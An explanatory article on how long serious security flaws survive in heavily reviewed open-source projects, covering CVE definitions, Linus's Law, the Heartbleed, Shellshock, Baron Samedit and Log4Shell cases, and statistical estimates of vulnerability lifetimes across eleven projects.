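# Longevity of critical bugs in heavily audited open-source code

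## What does it mean for a bug to survive in audited code?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Much of the internet runs on it, and experts have examined a few heavily relied-on projects for years, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Yet some of the worst security flaws on record went unreported in projects like these for years, and a few for decades. Knowing how long such flaws last, and why, helps in estimating how many remain.

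### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploitable vulnerabilities

A bug is any error that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Some bugs don't affect security, such as one that makes a photo viewer draw captions in the wrong color. But if the viewer doesn't check the caption length declared in a photo file, it can read past the end of the caption into other data in memory. A stranger's photo could then expose data that the computer's owner meant to keep private. That bug is also a vulnerability, because someone could use it to make the software do what its owner forbids. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, similarly define a vulnerability in terms of conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and advise against counting behavior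 that has no security impact.

A vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker can use it given how the software is built, configured and protected. The flaw in the photo viewer may be unusable in practice because the machine never opens strangers' photos, or because the operating system stops the program before anything leaks. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also separates exploitable vulnerabilities from vulnerabilities in general. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with the potential to be "effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". A vulnerability is "actively exploited" under the act if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has already used it without the system owner's permission.

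These distinctions are hard to apply to real code. According to *CVEs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the rest of the system runs on top of the kernel, and often nobody can tell when the bug is fixed. The project is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE number to any bugfix its team identifies as a potential security issue. It leaves users to work out which CVEs matter to them, and warns that many will not, since any one system uses only a small part of the kernel's source code. The number of kernel CVEs therefore depends on how cautious the team is as well as on how many bugs are dangerous.

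### Commits, records and ratings

An open-source project keeps its code in a version control system, which stores the code's history as a series of commits. Each commit records one change, along with its author and the time. Maintainers decide which commits go into the project's main copy. Researchers can often use this history to date a flaw by tracing the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them.

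Once someone discloses a vulnerability, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a numbered entry in the CVE Program's catalogue. The program authorizes several kinds of organization to assign the numbers, and many of them make the affected software. CVE records are an inconsistent unit for counting vulnerabilities. If a hundred products contain the same vulnerable library code, the rules allow one number for all of them. If the assigning organization cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability, under the program's rules it should err on the side of assigning a number. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) also points out that one record can cover several related programming errors.

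The catalogue is also growing so fast that older totals are a poor guide. In *SoK*, a survey of AI capabilities in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Many records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In its current versions, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database has long supplied many of these scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that the score "is not a measure of risk". Its scores cover only the innate characteristics of a flaw, not whether attackers are using it or whether a particular organization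 is exposed. When a vendor withholds details, the database's analysts assume the worst case, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, announced in 2026 that it would add scores and product details only to records that meet certain criteria, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is a poor measure of harm, because attackers are known to exploit few of them. Google's threat analysts counted 10,740 disclosures in August 2026 alone, but only 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited from January through August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). These figures can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities are exploitable, since attackers don't need to use every flaw they could, and nobody sees every attack.

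### How people and programs examine code

Code review is the most routine form of scrutiny. In a well-run project, someone other than the author reads each proposed change before it enters the main copy. In a commissioned audit, which is rarer, a sponsor pays outside specialists to read an agreed part of the code for a limited time and report what they find. Static analysis uses a program to search the source code for known patterns of error without running it. Fuzzing runs the software on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and checks for failures.

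Fuzzers and static analyzers find large numbers of candidate bugs. Many are false alarms, as Lbath and colleagues note, so human experts have had to sort the candidates, prove which are real and write the fixes. Since 2024, AI systems have begun to take over parts of that work, as well as the search itself.

### The dates in a vulnerability's life

Alexopoulos and colleagues use a simplified model in which a typical vulnerability has five dates: when a developer introduces it, when someone finds it, when someone discloses it to the public, when the project publishes a fix, and when the last affected machine installs that fix. Real cases can differ. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the project can disclose it and publish the fix at the same time. Some vendors fix a flaw silently and never disclose it.

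The time between finding a flaw and disclosing it is the hardest interval to observe, because whoever finds the flaw may sell it, use it or keep it secret instead of reporting it. In one of the older measurements that Lbath and colleagues collect, attacks on zero-days (vulnerabilities for which no fix exists when someone learns of them or uses them) went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. A flaw that seems undiscovered may therefore have been known to someone all along, so "latent" strictly means only that no one has yet reported it.

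Someone who reports a bug privately usually gives the maintainer a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release, for cases vendors fixed, stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Installation is slower. According to an earlier estimate in the same survey, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

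Those delays run to months, but a flaw commonly goes undiscovered for years. That period makes up most of what researchers call code lifetime, the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. Because a flaw can have several of each, Alexopoulos and colleagues measure from the first commit that contributed to the vulnerability to the last commit that helped to fix it. For example, one CVE record from 2019 describes missing checks in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers for several manufacturers. Five commits spread over eight years had contributed to the vulnerability, so its code lifetime is measured from the oldest error, though some of the others were much younger.

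Developers can also remove a flaw and later reintroduce it. In 2015 a developer introduced a bug that made the kernel release the same memory twice. About a year later another commit removed it while cleaning up the error handling, and nobody marked the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a commit that added new features brought the bug back, and the project fixed it again within a month. The Darmstadt researchers count the whole span as one lifetime because many users run "stable" versions that take only critical patches, so the cleanup commit would probably never have reached them.

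Code lifetime ends when the fix enters the project's own code, so it doesn't include the months afterward in which users remain exposed. It also excludes any time before the recorded history begins. Linux has kept its history in git, its present version control system, only since 2005, so a flaw that was already there on the first day looks younger than it is. To avoid that error, the researchers dropped such cases from the data they used to check their method.

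### What "heavily audited" covers

A project can be heavily audited without every line being closely examined, because each method of examination has limits. A reviewer reads the change at hand and may never open the older file it relies on. An audit covers the part that the sponsor paid for. A static analyzer detects the patterns its developers built into it. A fuzzer tests only the code that its inputs reach. A line added before review was strict, in a component that few people use, could plausibly escape all four for as long as the project exists.

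Open-source contributors choose which code to read, and they tend to choose code they use. Old drivers for discontinued hardware, support for obsolete file formats and rarely enabled options get less attention, even though they may ship to every user.

The reason people read the code also matters. In the double-free case, at least one developer worked on the faulty code closely enough to remove the error, yet nobody recorded that it was a security problem. Reading code to tidy it differs from reading it to find out how it could be abused, and a commit history does not show which kind of reading took place.

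### The claim that enough eyeballs make bugs shallow

The best-known argument that open code should not contain old flaws comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), an essay that became a book in 1999, compares two ways of building software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in private and releases rarely. In the "bazaar", modeled on Linux, developers release early and often and let anyone contribute. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

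The same chapter also makes a more careful claim that, with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix will be obvious to somebody. One flaw that lasted twenty years refutes the slogan's claim about "all" bugs but not this weaker claim about "almost every" problem, so famous cases alone cannot settle whether the weaker claim is true. Evidence that bugs often survive for a long time in closely watched code would count against it.

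Raymond argues that having more users and developers helps find bugs because they vary. Each user stresses the program slightly differently, and each developer brings different tools and habits. More people may not make the hardest bug simpler, but they raise the chance that one of them is equipped to see it. They can also debug in parallel, since they hardly need to coordinate with one another. Torvalds added, in a correction Raymond thought important, that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

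This argument is persuasive for ordinary bugs but less so for vulnerabilities. Raymond's evidence was that Linux had relatively few bugs and ran for months or years without stopping, and users notice a bug that stops their machine. But ordinary photos state their caption lengths correctly, so millions of people could use the photo viewer every day without triggering its flaw. Adding such users increases the number of eyeballs in Raymond's sense but barely improves the chance of finding the flaw.

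Critics argued loudly against the law in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. In *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote that the notion that open source is inherently more secure "needs to be squashed". The programmer Jeff Atwood was more sympathetic. In *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, published on Coding Horror, he still held that public code probably gets better review than code only ten employees can see, but he called Heartbleed a turning point for the law.

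That argument was about human reviewers, who are scarce and get tired. AI tools can now reread every line of a large project without tiring. Lbath and colleagues found that between July and October 2026, High and Critical bugs that were at least ten years old entered the public records at 6 to 11 times the previous year's monthly rate. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, and outside the Linux kernel the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3% of records. Few records identify the tool that found the bug, so the share due to AI is also uncertain.

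What a tireless searcher will find depends on why the old flaws lasted. If they lasted mainly because nobody looked in the right place, searching everywhere should turn up most of the remaining flaws fairly soon, after which new finds should become rarer. If they lasted because they were hard to recognize even when someone looked directly at them, more searching alone will not be enough, and each improvement in skill may expose more flaws. Raymond's mechanism also depends on variety among searchers, and a thousand copies of one AI model supply far more hours than a thousand volunteers but perhaps much less variety. Researchers can study only the flaws already found, and it is unclear how much these reveal about the flaws a tireless searcher could still find.

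## How did Heartbleed, Shellshock, Baron Samedit and Log4Shell stay hidden?

Four of the best-known vulnerabilities in open-source software went unreported for two to twenty-five years. Much of the world's computing depended on the affected programs, and investigators have since worked out in some detail how reviewers and tools missed the flaws.

### Heartbleed

Version 1.0.1 of the OpenSSL encryption library introduced the heartbeat extension in March 2012, according to Security Boulevard's *SSL/TLS heartbeat read overrun aka 64kb memory leak (CVE-2014-0160)*. With this extension, one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back, which confirms that the connection still works. The message includes its own length, but OpenSSL did not check that length against the amount of data it had received. If the length was too large, OpenSSL filled the rest of its reply with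 whatever came next in memory.

This is the same kind of mistake as the caption error in the photo viewer, with far worse consequences. OpenSSL's advisory, *TLS heartbeat read overrun (CVE-2014-0160)* (2014), reports that the bug could leak up to 64 kilobytes of memory. That memory could hold login details and secret keys, according to a US government alert, US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*.

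Heartbleed went unreported for two years before two groups found it independently within two weeks of each other. The security specialist David A. Wheeler gives the dates in his essay *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014, with later additions). Neel Mehta and colleagues at Google found the bug on March 21, 2014, while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on April 2 with a fuzzer. OpenSSL published its advisory on April 7, with a fix that took only a few lines of code.

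A reviewer had read the heartbeat code, and people routinely ran analysis tools on OpenSSL, but neither caught Heartbleed. Only one person worked on the project full time. The bug reads past the end of a block of memory, a textbook error that many static analyzers look for. Synopsys' *detecting heartbleed with static analysis* acknowledges that the free scanning service for one such analyzer, Coverity, had found other defects in OpenSSL but not this one. Coverity's makers then wrote a new rule that does detect it.

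Wheeler found much the same with other commercial analyzers and blames the complexity of OpenSSL's code, which passes data through several layers of indirection. GrammaTech had a method of tracing untrusted network data through a program, but left it off because it was too slow. When the company switched it on for the right section of the code, the method found the bug. Wheeler doesn't count that as a success, since it depended on knowing where to look. After the disclosure, an unnamed person at a government laboratory reported that CQual++, a free research tool, had found Heartbleed without special settings, but also called the tool "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

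Ordinary tests were also unlikely to catch Heartbleed. Developers mostly test that correct input produces correct output, and a correct heartbeat message got a correct reply. Some projects also measure which lines of code their tests run, but this only identifies existing lines that no test reaches, so it can't reveal a missing check like the one that caused Heartbleed.

Fuzzers send incorrect input by design, but most of them detect a problem only when a program crashes. Writing past the end of a block of memory often causes a crash, but reading past it usually doesn't, so a fuzzer could have triggered Heartbleed and recorded nothing unusual. One way around this was to use a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that turns a hidden memory error into a visible crash. The widely available AddressSanitizer had been out since 2012. Codenomicon instead had its fuzzer examine the replies. The fuzzer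 raised a warning because a small request had drawn a very large response, and then an alarm because of what the response contained.

A year after Heartbleed was disclosed, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck tested whether fuzzing could have found it. His *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015) reports that a fairly simple set-up rediscovered the flaw without any prior knowledge of its specifics. The set-up combined AddressSanitizer with a free fuzzer, american fuzzy lop (AFL), and a harness, the small program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to one part of the code. According to Böck's slides, *Fix all the bugs*, it found the flaw in about six hours, and Kostya Serebryany later cut this to five minutes with another fuzzer, LibFuzzer.

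By 2015, anyone who had built the right harness could find Heartbleed with a few hours of computing. It is less clear that this was true in 2014. Böck thought AFL had probably not been good enough then to find the flaw in a straightforward way. Michal Zalewski (2015), who wrote AFL, still asked why nobody had tried, and whether the set-up had been "too counterintuitive". Software vendors had told him that they had no time for open-source projects, which he found unconvincing because a find like this would have brought them so much credit. In a message quoted in a mailing-list reply by Wheeler (2015), he also wrote that he tried to be skeptical when others claimed such finds for their tools, and that it was only fair to treat AFL the same way.

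### Shellshock

Bash is a shell, a program that runs commands typed by people or stored in scripts. On Unix-like systems such as Linux, programs use environment variables, which are named pieces of text, to pass information to the programs they start. On August 5, 1989, Brian Fox, then Bash's lead developer, added a way to pass functions (named sequences of commands) from one copy of Bash to another in these variables. *Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) takes this date from the project's change log and corrects early reports that gave 1992.

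When a new copy of Bash started, it checked every variable for the characters that mark a function and read in any function it found. It should have stopped at the end of the function, but it also ran any commands that followed. *CVE-2014-6271* (Weimer, 2014), one of the first public notices, explained that this happened whatever the variable's name.

In 1989 the Shellshock flaw did little harm, because anyone who could set Bash's environment variables could usually run commands anyway. Specialists still assume that an attacker who controls all of a program's environment variables already controls the program. Then web servers appeared, and many of them passed details of each visitor's request to other programs in environment variables. If one of those programs used Bash, a visitor could put commands in a request and Bash would run them. The faulty code had not changed, but this new use of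 Bash made it exploitable over a network.

Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, were less exposed to Shellshock because they had switched most background scripts to a smaller shell called dash, mainly for speed.

Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock on the morning of September 12, 2014, and reported it the same day. He did so without a tool, while thinking about a vulnerability he had previously discovered in the GNU C library. That vulnerability also involved environment variables, and Bash's design had made it worse, so he had reason to distrust how Bash handled them.

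Fox described the import mechanism, including the characters it used, in a public post in September 1989. But Bash's manual mentioned only that functions could pass between copies of Bash, not how, and few people used the feature. Wheeler had used Bash daily since about 1995 without knowing the feature existed, and Zalewski, who had written a good deal of Bash code, hadn't known either. The developers of ksh, another shell, had deliberately left out function imports. Zalewski told Wheeler that before Shellshock was discovered, most people wouldn't have thought auditing Bash was worth the time and money.

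People found more bugs in Bash within hours of Shellshock's disclosure. Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, had privately prepared fixes by September 16, and the flaw was announced publicly on September 24. About seven hours later, Tavis Ormandy of Google posted an error in Bash's parser, the part that interprets commands, that bypassed the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014), a catalogue entry for the original flaw, describes the first fix as incorrect. Researchers soon found four more parser errors, for a total of six CVE records. Zalewski found two of the four by fuzzing with AFL.

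The flaws in those six records all arose because the import feature exposed the whole parser, a large piece of code that nobody had designed to withstand hostile input. Fox told *Wired* in 2014 that going 27 years before anyone found such a bug was impressive, but the burst of finds that September suggests that for most of those years people weren't looking for security flaws in the parser.

### Baron Samedit

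Sudo lets people run a program with another user's privileges, by default those of the superuser (or "root"), who controls the whole machine. Most, if not all, Unix-like systems include it, according to *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), a summary by Qualys, the security company that found the flaw. Because sudo is so widespread and a serious mistake in it can give an attacker control of the entire computer, it is an obvious place to look for vulnerabilities.

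The error lay in how two parts of sudo handled backslashes. When sudo runs a command through a shell, one part escapes each special character by putting a backslash in front of it, so that the shell will treat the character as plain text. A later part removes the backslashes so that sudo can check the command against its rules and log it. It does this by skipping each backslash and copying the character after it. If a piece of text ended in a single backslash, the code would skip past the end of the text, keep copying, and overrun the memory set aside for the copy.

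That should be impossible, because the first part doubles every backslash. But Qualys' *Baron Samedit* (2021) explains that the two parts ran under "slightly different conditions". Sudo rejects the obvious combinations of options that would run the second part without the first, but Qualys found one way of starting the program that escaped this check. Anyone with an account on the machine could then become the superuser, even with default settings.

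A developer introduced the mismatch in July 2011. Qualys reported it on January 13, 2021, according to Security Affairs' *Heap-based buffer overflow in Linux Sudo allows local users to gain root*, and published it on January 26. Qualys listed affected versions starting at 1.8.2. Sudo's own advisory, *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*, also lists the older versions 1.7.7 to 1.7.10p9.

In its analysis of Baron Samedit, Qualys compared the conditions under which sudo adds and removes backslashes, and considered whether sudo could remove them without first adding them. The answer at first "seems" to be no, and a hurried reviewer following the same reasoning could reasonably have stopped there. Someone reading only the code that removes backslashes would have had even less reason for concern, since that code was safe as long as the code that adds them had run first.

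Unlike Heartbleed, this error could crash the program without any special instrumentation, so a basic fuzzer should have detected it if its inputs had reached the flawed code. Fuzzers probably missed it because of how people set them up. In the usual setup described in *Fix all the bugs*, AFL changes the contents of a sample file and passes it to the program. But sudo takes its instructions from the command line, and triggering the flaw also depended on how sudo was started. A fuzzer that only varied files would never have produced the right combination.

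### Log4Shell

Many programs written in the Java language use a free package called Log4j to write logs, which are running records of what a program does. A team of volunteers maintains Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation. People downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects relied on it by mid-December. These figures come from the US government's inquiry into the flaw, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

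In July 2013 a community member requested a new feature for Log4j and supplied the code. Log4j could already replace certain expressions with values it looked up. The new code let it look them up through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard part of Java that fetches data and objects by name, including from other computers. The project team reviewed the code and accepted it on July 18. But Log4j also looked up expressions inside the messages it recorded, and those messages often include text from strangers, such as a username someone has just typed. A stranger could therefore make Log4j fetch code from a computer they chose and run it.

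An engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team reported Log4Shell to Apache on November 24, 2021, eight years and four months after the Log4j team accepted the feature that made it possible. The National Vulnerability Database rated its severity 10.0, the maximum.

The Log4j lookup that Log4Shell exploited worked as designed. Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have found the danger, but that the volunteers running the project in 2013 lacked the resources for one. Both judgments were made after the flaw was known, when it was clear what a review should have looked for.

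The board lists several earlier public warnings about JNDI, though not about Log4j in particular. In 2015, two researchers showed how attackers could take over Java programs that turned untrusted data back into live objects, and JNDI can be made to do this conversion. A 2016 talk at Black Hat, a large security conference, demonstrated how to use JNDI lookups to run code on a victim's machine. Further research on related techniques followed in 2017 and 2019.

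Log4j's team accepted the feature in 2013, about three years before the Black Hat talk, so the reviewers could not have learned from it. From 2016 on, anyone who knew about both the talk and the feature could have seen the problem, but nobody reported it for another five years. The code had already passed review, and apparently nobody rechecked it after the talk.

As with Shellshock, the first report led to others. Apache released a fix for Log4Shell on December 10, and by December 28 researchers had reported four more vulnerabilities. Three required new releases of the current version, and the fourth was in an older generation of Log4j.

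### Comparing the four cases

| Flaw | Time before first report | Kind of error | Would a fuzzer have seen a crash? | Main reason people missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | About 2 years (2012–2014) | Missing length check, so OpenSSL read past the end of a message | Only with a sanitizer | Few reviewers, and an error with no visible symptom |
| Shellshock | 25 years (1989–2014) | Bash ran text that followed an imported function | No, though fuzzing found two of the related flaws | A use the authors never foresaw |
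| Baron Samedit | About 9½ years (2011–2021) | Two parts of sudo disagreed about whether text had been escaped | Yes, if its inputs had reached the code | An error that existed only between two pieces of code |
| Log4Shell | 8 years 4 months (2013–2021) | Log messages could trigger lookups that loaded outside code | No | A feature that no one regarded as a bug |

These periods end with the first report, but someone else may have known about the flaws earlier. There is some evidence against that for Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Wheeler cites a study of traffic recorded at four points on the internet, which found no Heartbleed attacks before the disclosure, though it can't rule out a few targeted ones. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed both classified and public information on Log4j. The earliest activity it learned of began on December 1, 2021, a week after the report to Apache, and looked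 like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

The last column of the table is a matter of judgment, because most of the cases had more than one cause. Bash imported functions by design, so Shellshock could also count as a feature that no one regarded as a bug. Log4Shell arose from the interaction between Log4j and JNDI, but the project also had few reviewers. Separating the causes is still useful because they call for different remedies.

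A shortage of reviewers is in principle the easiest cause to fix, because with more people or computing time, someone would eventually check the neglected code. Heartbleed fits this explanation best. It was a familiar kind of error in a project with one full-time developer, and a fuzzer later found it in hours. But time alone wasn't enough, because someone also had to think of building a harness for that part of OpenSSL and adding a sanitizer. Companies that ran analysis tools on the code had enough computers and still missed the bug.

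More review time would have helped less with Bash. In 1989, people reasonably assumed that environment variables came from a trusted user, and a reviewer who assumed this could have reread the import code many times without seeing a problem. The change was outside the code, so to find the flaw, a reviewer had to ask who could now put text into those variables. That required knowing about web servers as well as Bash. This kind of flaw can also appear in code that was safe when it was audited, so an audit gradually loses value even if nobody changes the code.

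Errors between two pieces of code are hard to spot for a different reason, which is partly the number of possible pairs. A program with 1,000 functions has nearly 500,000 pairs of functions that might rely on each other. Most of those pairs are unrelated, and good reviewers know which ones to check, but they usually see one change at a time. To find sudo's flaw, a reviewer had to compare two conditions in distant parts of the code and notice that they didn't quite match.

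When a feature is itself the problem, even a perfect comparison of the code with its specification will find nothing wrong. A fuzzer has no crash to detect, and a test that checks whether Log4j performs lookups correctly will pass. Someone has to decide that the software should not do what its developers intended. Crispin Cowan, a security researcher, made a similar point about Shellshock when he told Wheeler that commands slipped into data are much harder to detect than corrupted memory.

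Only one of these reasons is mainly about the amount of searching. Persistent searching without any particular insight would probably have found Heartbleed, and might have found Baron Samedit, the sudo flaw, by trying enough combinations of options. Finding Shellshock and Log4Shell would have required some idea of where a program's input comes from and what that input should be allowed to do.

### Linus's Law and the speed of the fixes

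If "all bugs are shallow" means that someone will soon find them, these cases refute it. Bash had an enormous number of users, many of them programmers, yet Shellshock stayed hidden for twenty-five years. In all four cases, the bug was found by security specialists or people already thinking about security, rather than by ordinary users who ran into a problem. We would expect this if normal use almost never triggers a vulnerability.

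Defenders of open source can reply that openness helped once the flaws were known, and Shellshock is a good example. The maintainer and a few vendors' security teams worked privately on a fix, which failed on its first day in public. Less than three hours after the announcement, Florian Weimer of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, pointed out that the patched Bash still read functions from variables with any name. The next day he posted a general solution that required special names for variables that carry functions. It combined suggestions from Zalewski and another developer, Eric Blake.

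Wheeler calculates that Red Hat's customers had this fix about 32 hours after Ormandy's post. Other Linux distributors were about as fast, and none had to wait for Ramey, who adopted the approach in Bash itself on September 27. The developers of NetBSD, another operating system, disabled automatic imports altogether. If Bash had been closed software, customers would have had to wait for the one company that could change the code.

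This fits Raymond's more careful claim about "almost every" problem and supports Torvalds' remark that finding a problem is the bigger challenge. In these cases the crowd was bad at noticing a flaw, but very good at understanding it and finding related ones once someone had pointed it out. Defenders are right that the fixes came quickly, but repairing a flaw within days does little to offset twenty-five years of exposure.

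Repairing a flaw in public can also reveal it to attackers before the fix is released. Apache's developers discussed their Log4j fix in public from November 29, 2021, and posted a trial version on December 6, before most users knew there was a problem. On December 9 a Chinese security company published a partly obscured demonstration of the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify this. Apache moved its release up to December 10. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

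These cases don't show whether open code is safer than closed code, because there is no closed version of Bash or Log4j to compare with. Access to the source helped Google find Heartbleed and Qualys find the sudo flaw. But Codenomicon's method needed only the program's replies, so it would have worked just as well on closed software.

### What four famous cases can't show

These flaws are well known because they were severe, affected a huge number of machines and, in some cases, were old. If a reviewer catches a similar mistake the day after someone writes it, nobody names it, and it may never get a CVE record. Choosing famous cases therefore favors flaws that survived a long time, and four such cases can't show whether surviving for twenty-five years is rare or fairly common among serious flaws.

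The four cases in the table also can't show how often each reason applies, because memorable flaws may well be unusual in how they arose, as Zalewski thought the Bash bug was. The explanations all come from people who already knew what the flaw was, which makes it easy to overestimate how findable it was and to settle on a single cause. To estimate a typical lifetime, researchers have to date every vulnerability a project has fixed, including the hundreds that nobody remembers.

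## How old are security flaws when they are found?

Vulnerabilities in major open-source projects have typically been in the code for about three to five years when they are fixed. This code lifetime is hard to measure because, although the fix is easy to find in a project's history, the change that introduced the flaw is not.

### Why the start date is hard to find

An obvious way to date a flaw is to find the commit that last changed the lines its fix removed. The version control system git has a command for this called "blame".

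However, the last commit to change a line may not be the one that introduced the error. Suppose a developer writes a faulty line in 2010, another renames a variable in it in 2015, and a third corrects it in 2018. The blame command shows the 2015 commit, so the flaw looks three years old instead of eight. A flaw can also look too old, for example if the fix rewrites a harmless line that is much older than the flaw.

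A missing check, like the one behind Heartbleed, is even harder to date because the fix may only add lines, which have no earlier history. Li and Paxson's 2017 paper, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, found that 22.8% of the fixing commits it analyzed only added lines. When the flaw is a mismatch between two pieces of code, like the one in sudo, there may be no single faulty line.

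Even the commit that introduced a flaw may give only a rough date for the mistake. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 large Linux kernel commits that had introduced vulnerabilities. Most added complete new features or reorganized existing code, and one added a file system of more than 24,000 lines. Kernel maintainers often combine many small changes into one commit before accepting them, so the commit shows when a feature arrived but not when someone made the mistake. Many other kernel flaws trace back to the first git commit. Torvalds chose not to include the kernel's earlier history in git, although it was available, so git doesn't show when those flaws were introduced.

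People who check these dates by hand also make mistakes. The VCCFinder paper, which describes a tool that looks for risky commits, reports a manual check of 96 commits that its method had picked as the source of a vulnerability, in which 96% of the picks were judged correct. When Alexopoulos and colleagues later tried the same method on flaws with known origins, it picked the right commit only about 40% of the time.

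### Useful averages from unreliable dates

Alexopoulos and colleagues realized that they could estimate the average lifetime of vulnerabilities from dates that were about right on average, without finding the exact commit that introduced each flaw.

The researchers looked up the last commit to change each line that a fix removed. Where a fix added a block of code, they did the same for the lines just before and after it, since a missing check usually belongs next to the code it should protect. They skipped tests, comments and blank lines. They also skipped new functions, because a developer can put those almost anywhere in a file. A single added line counted only if it looked important, for example if it contained "if" or "return".

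This usually produced several candidate commits. The researchers took the average of their dates and gave more weight to commits that came up more often:

estimated start = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here d₁ is the date of the first candidate commit, b₁ is the number of times the search led to it, and so on. If the search leads three times to a commit from January 2010 and once to a commit from January 2014, the estimated start is January 2011. The code may not have changed that month, but that doesn't matter for an average.

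To test the method, the researchers collected 1,171 CVEs whose origins other people had already traced. Of these, 885 came from Linux, 226 from Chromium (the project behind Google's Chrome browser) and 60 from the Apache HTTP Server. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the estimates averaged 117 days too long. But the errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so the estimate for any one flaw could easily be wrong by two years or more.

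An average age is much more reliable than the estimate for a single flaw because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flaws. The researchers calculated a 95% margin of error of about 395 days for an average of 20 flaws, the minimum they set, and 176 days for an average of 100.

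However, if the method makes most flaws in a project look too old, averaging over more of them won't remove the bias. In the test, the average estimate was 163 days too high for Linux and 38 days too low for Chromium, which is small compared with lifetimes of years. The researchers had no known origins to test against for the other eight projects they studied. They also left out kernel flaws older than the git history, so the test didn't measure how well the method dates the oldest flaws.

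### Ages in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues compiled lifetimes for 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, using known dates where they had them and estimates for the rest. The average lifetime was 1,501 days (4.1 years), and the median was 1,078 days (just under three years). All of this data predates AI-driven search.

| Project | What it does | Average lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
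|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Records network traffic | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| PHP | Runs programs in the PHP language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts network traffic | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| Apache HTTP Server | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| Wireshark | Analyzes network traffic | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| QEMU | Emulates other computers | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 1,733 | 1,364 |
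| Firefox | Web browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| FFmpeg | Processes audio and video | 1,092 | 846 |
| Chromium | Web browser | 758 | 585 |

The average flaw in tcpdump lasted four times as long as the average flaw in Chromium. One possible reason is that people search Chromium more thoroughly. Another is that Chromium's developers replace its code more often, which leaves fewer old lines where a flaw could survive.

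The overall average mostly reflects Chromium, Firefox and Linux, which had about three quarters of the flaws. Weighting every project equally raises the average to 1,943 days.

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t days is about e^(−t/1501). On this curve, half of the flaws last less than 1,041 days, half of the rest last less than another 1,041 days, and so on. The average is well above the median because a few flaws last a very long time. In the actual data, a tenth of the flaws lasted less than 188 days and a tenth lasted more than 3,520 days, or 9.6 years.

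Compared with these flaws, Heartbleed was fairly young at two years, especially for OpenSSL. The sudo flaw, at about nine and a half years, was close to the oldest tenth. Shellshock's 25 years are harder to judge because the exponential curve fits well only up to about 5,000 days (13.7 years), which covers 98% of the flaws. The data contain fewer extremely old flaws than the curve predicts, which is expected because much of the code isn't that old itself.

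### Do some kinds of flaw last longer?

Li and Paxson found that the lifetimes of flaws differed widely by type. The median was 230 days for SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 781 days for buffer overflows, where a program goes past the end of a block of memory. They suggested that flaws like SQL injection often sit in a small piece of code that is easy to reason about. Thousands of people may also visit an affected website, making it more likely that someone will stumble on the problem.

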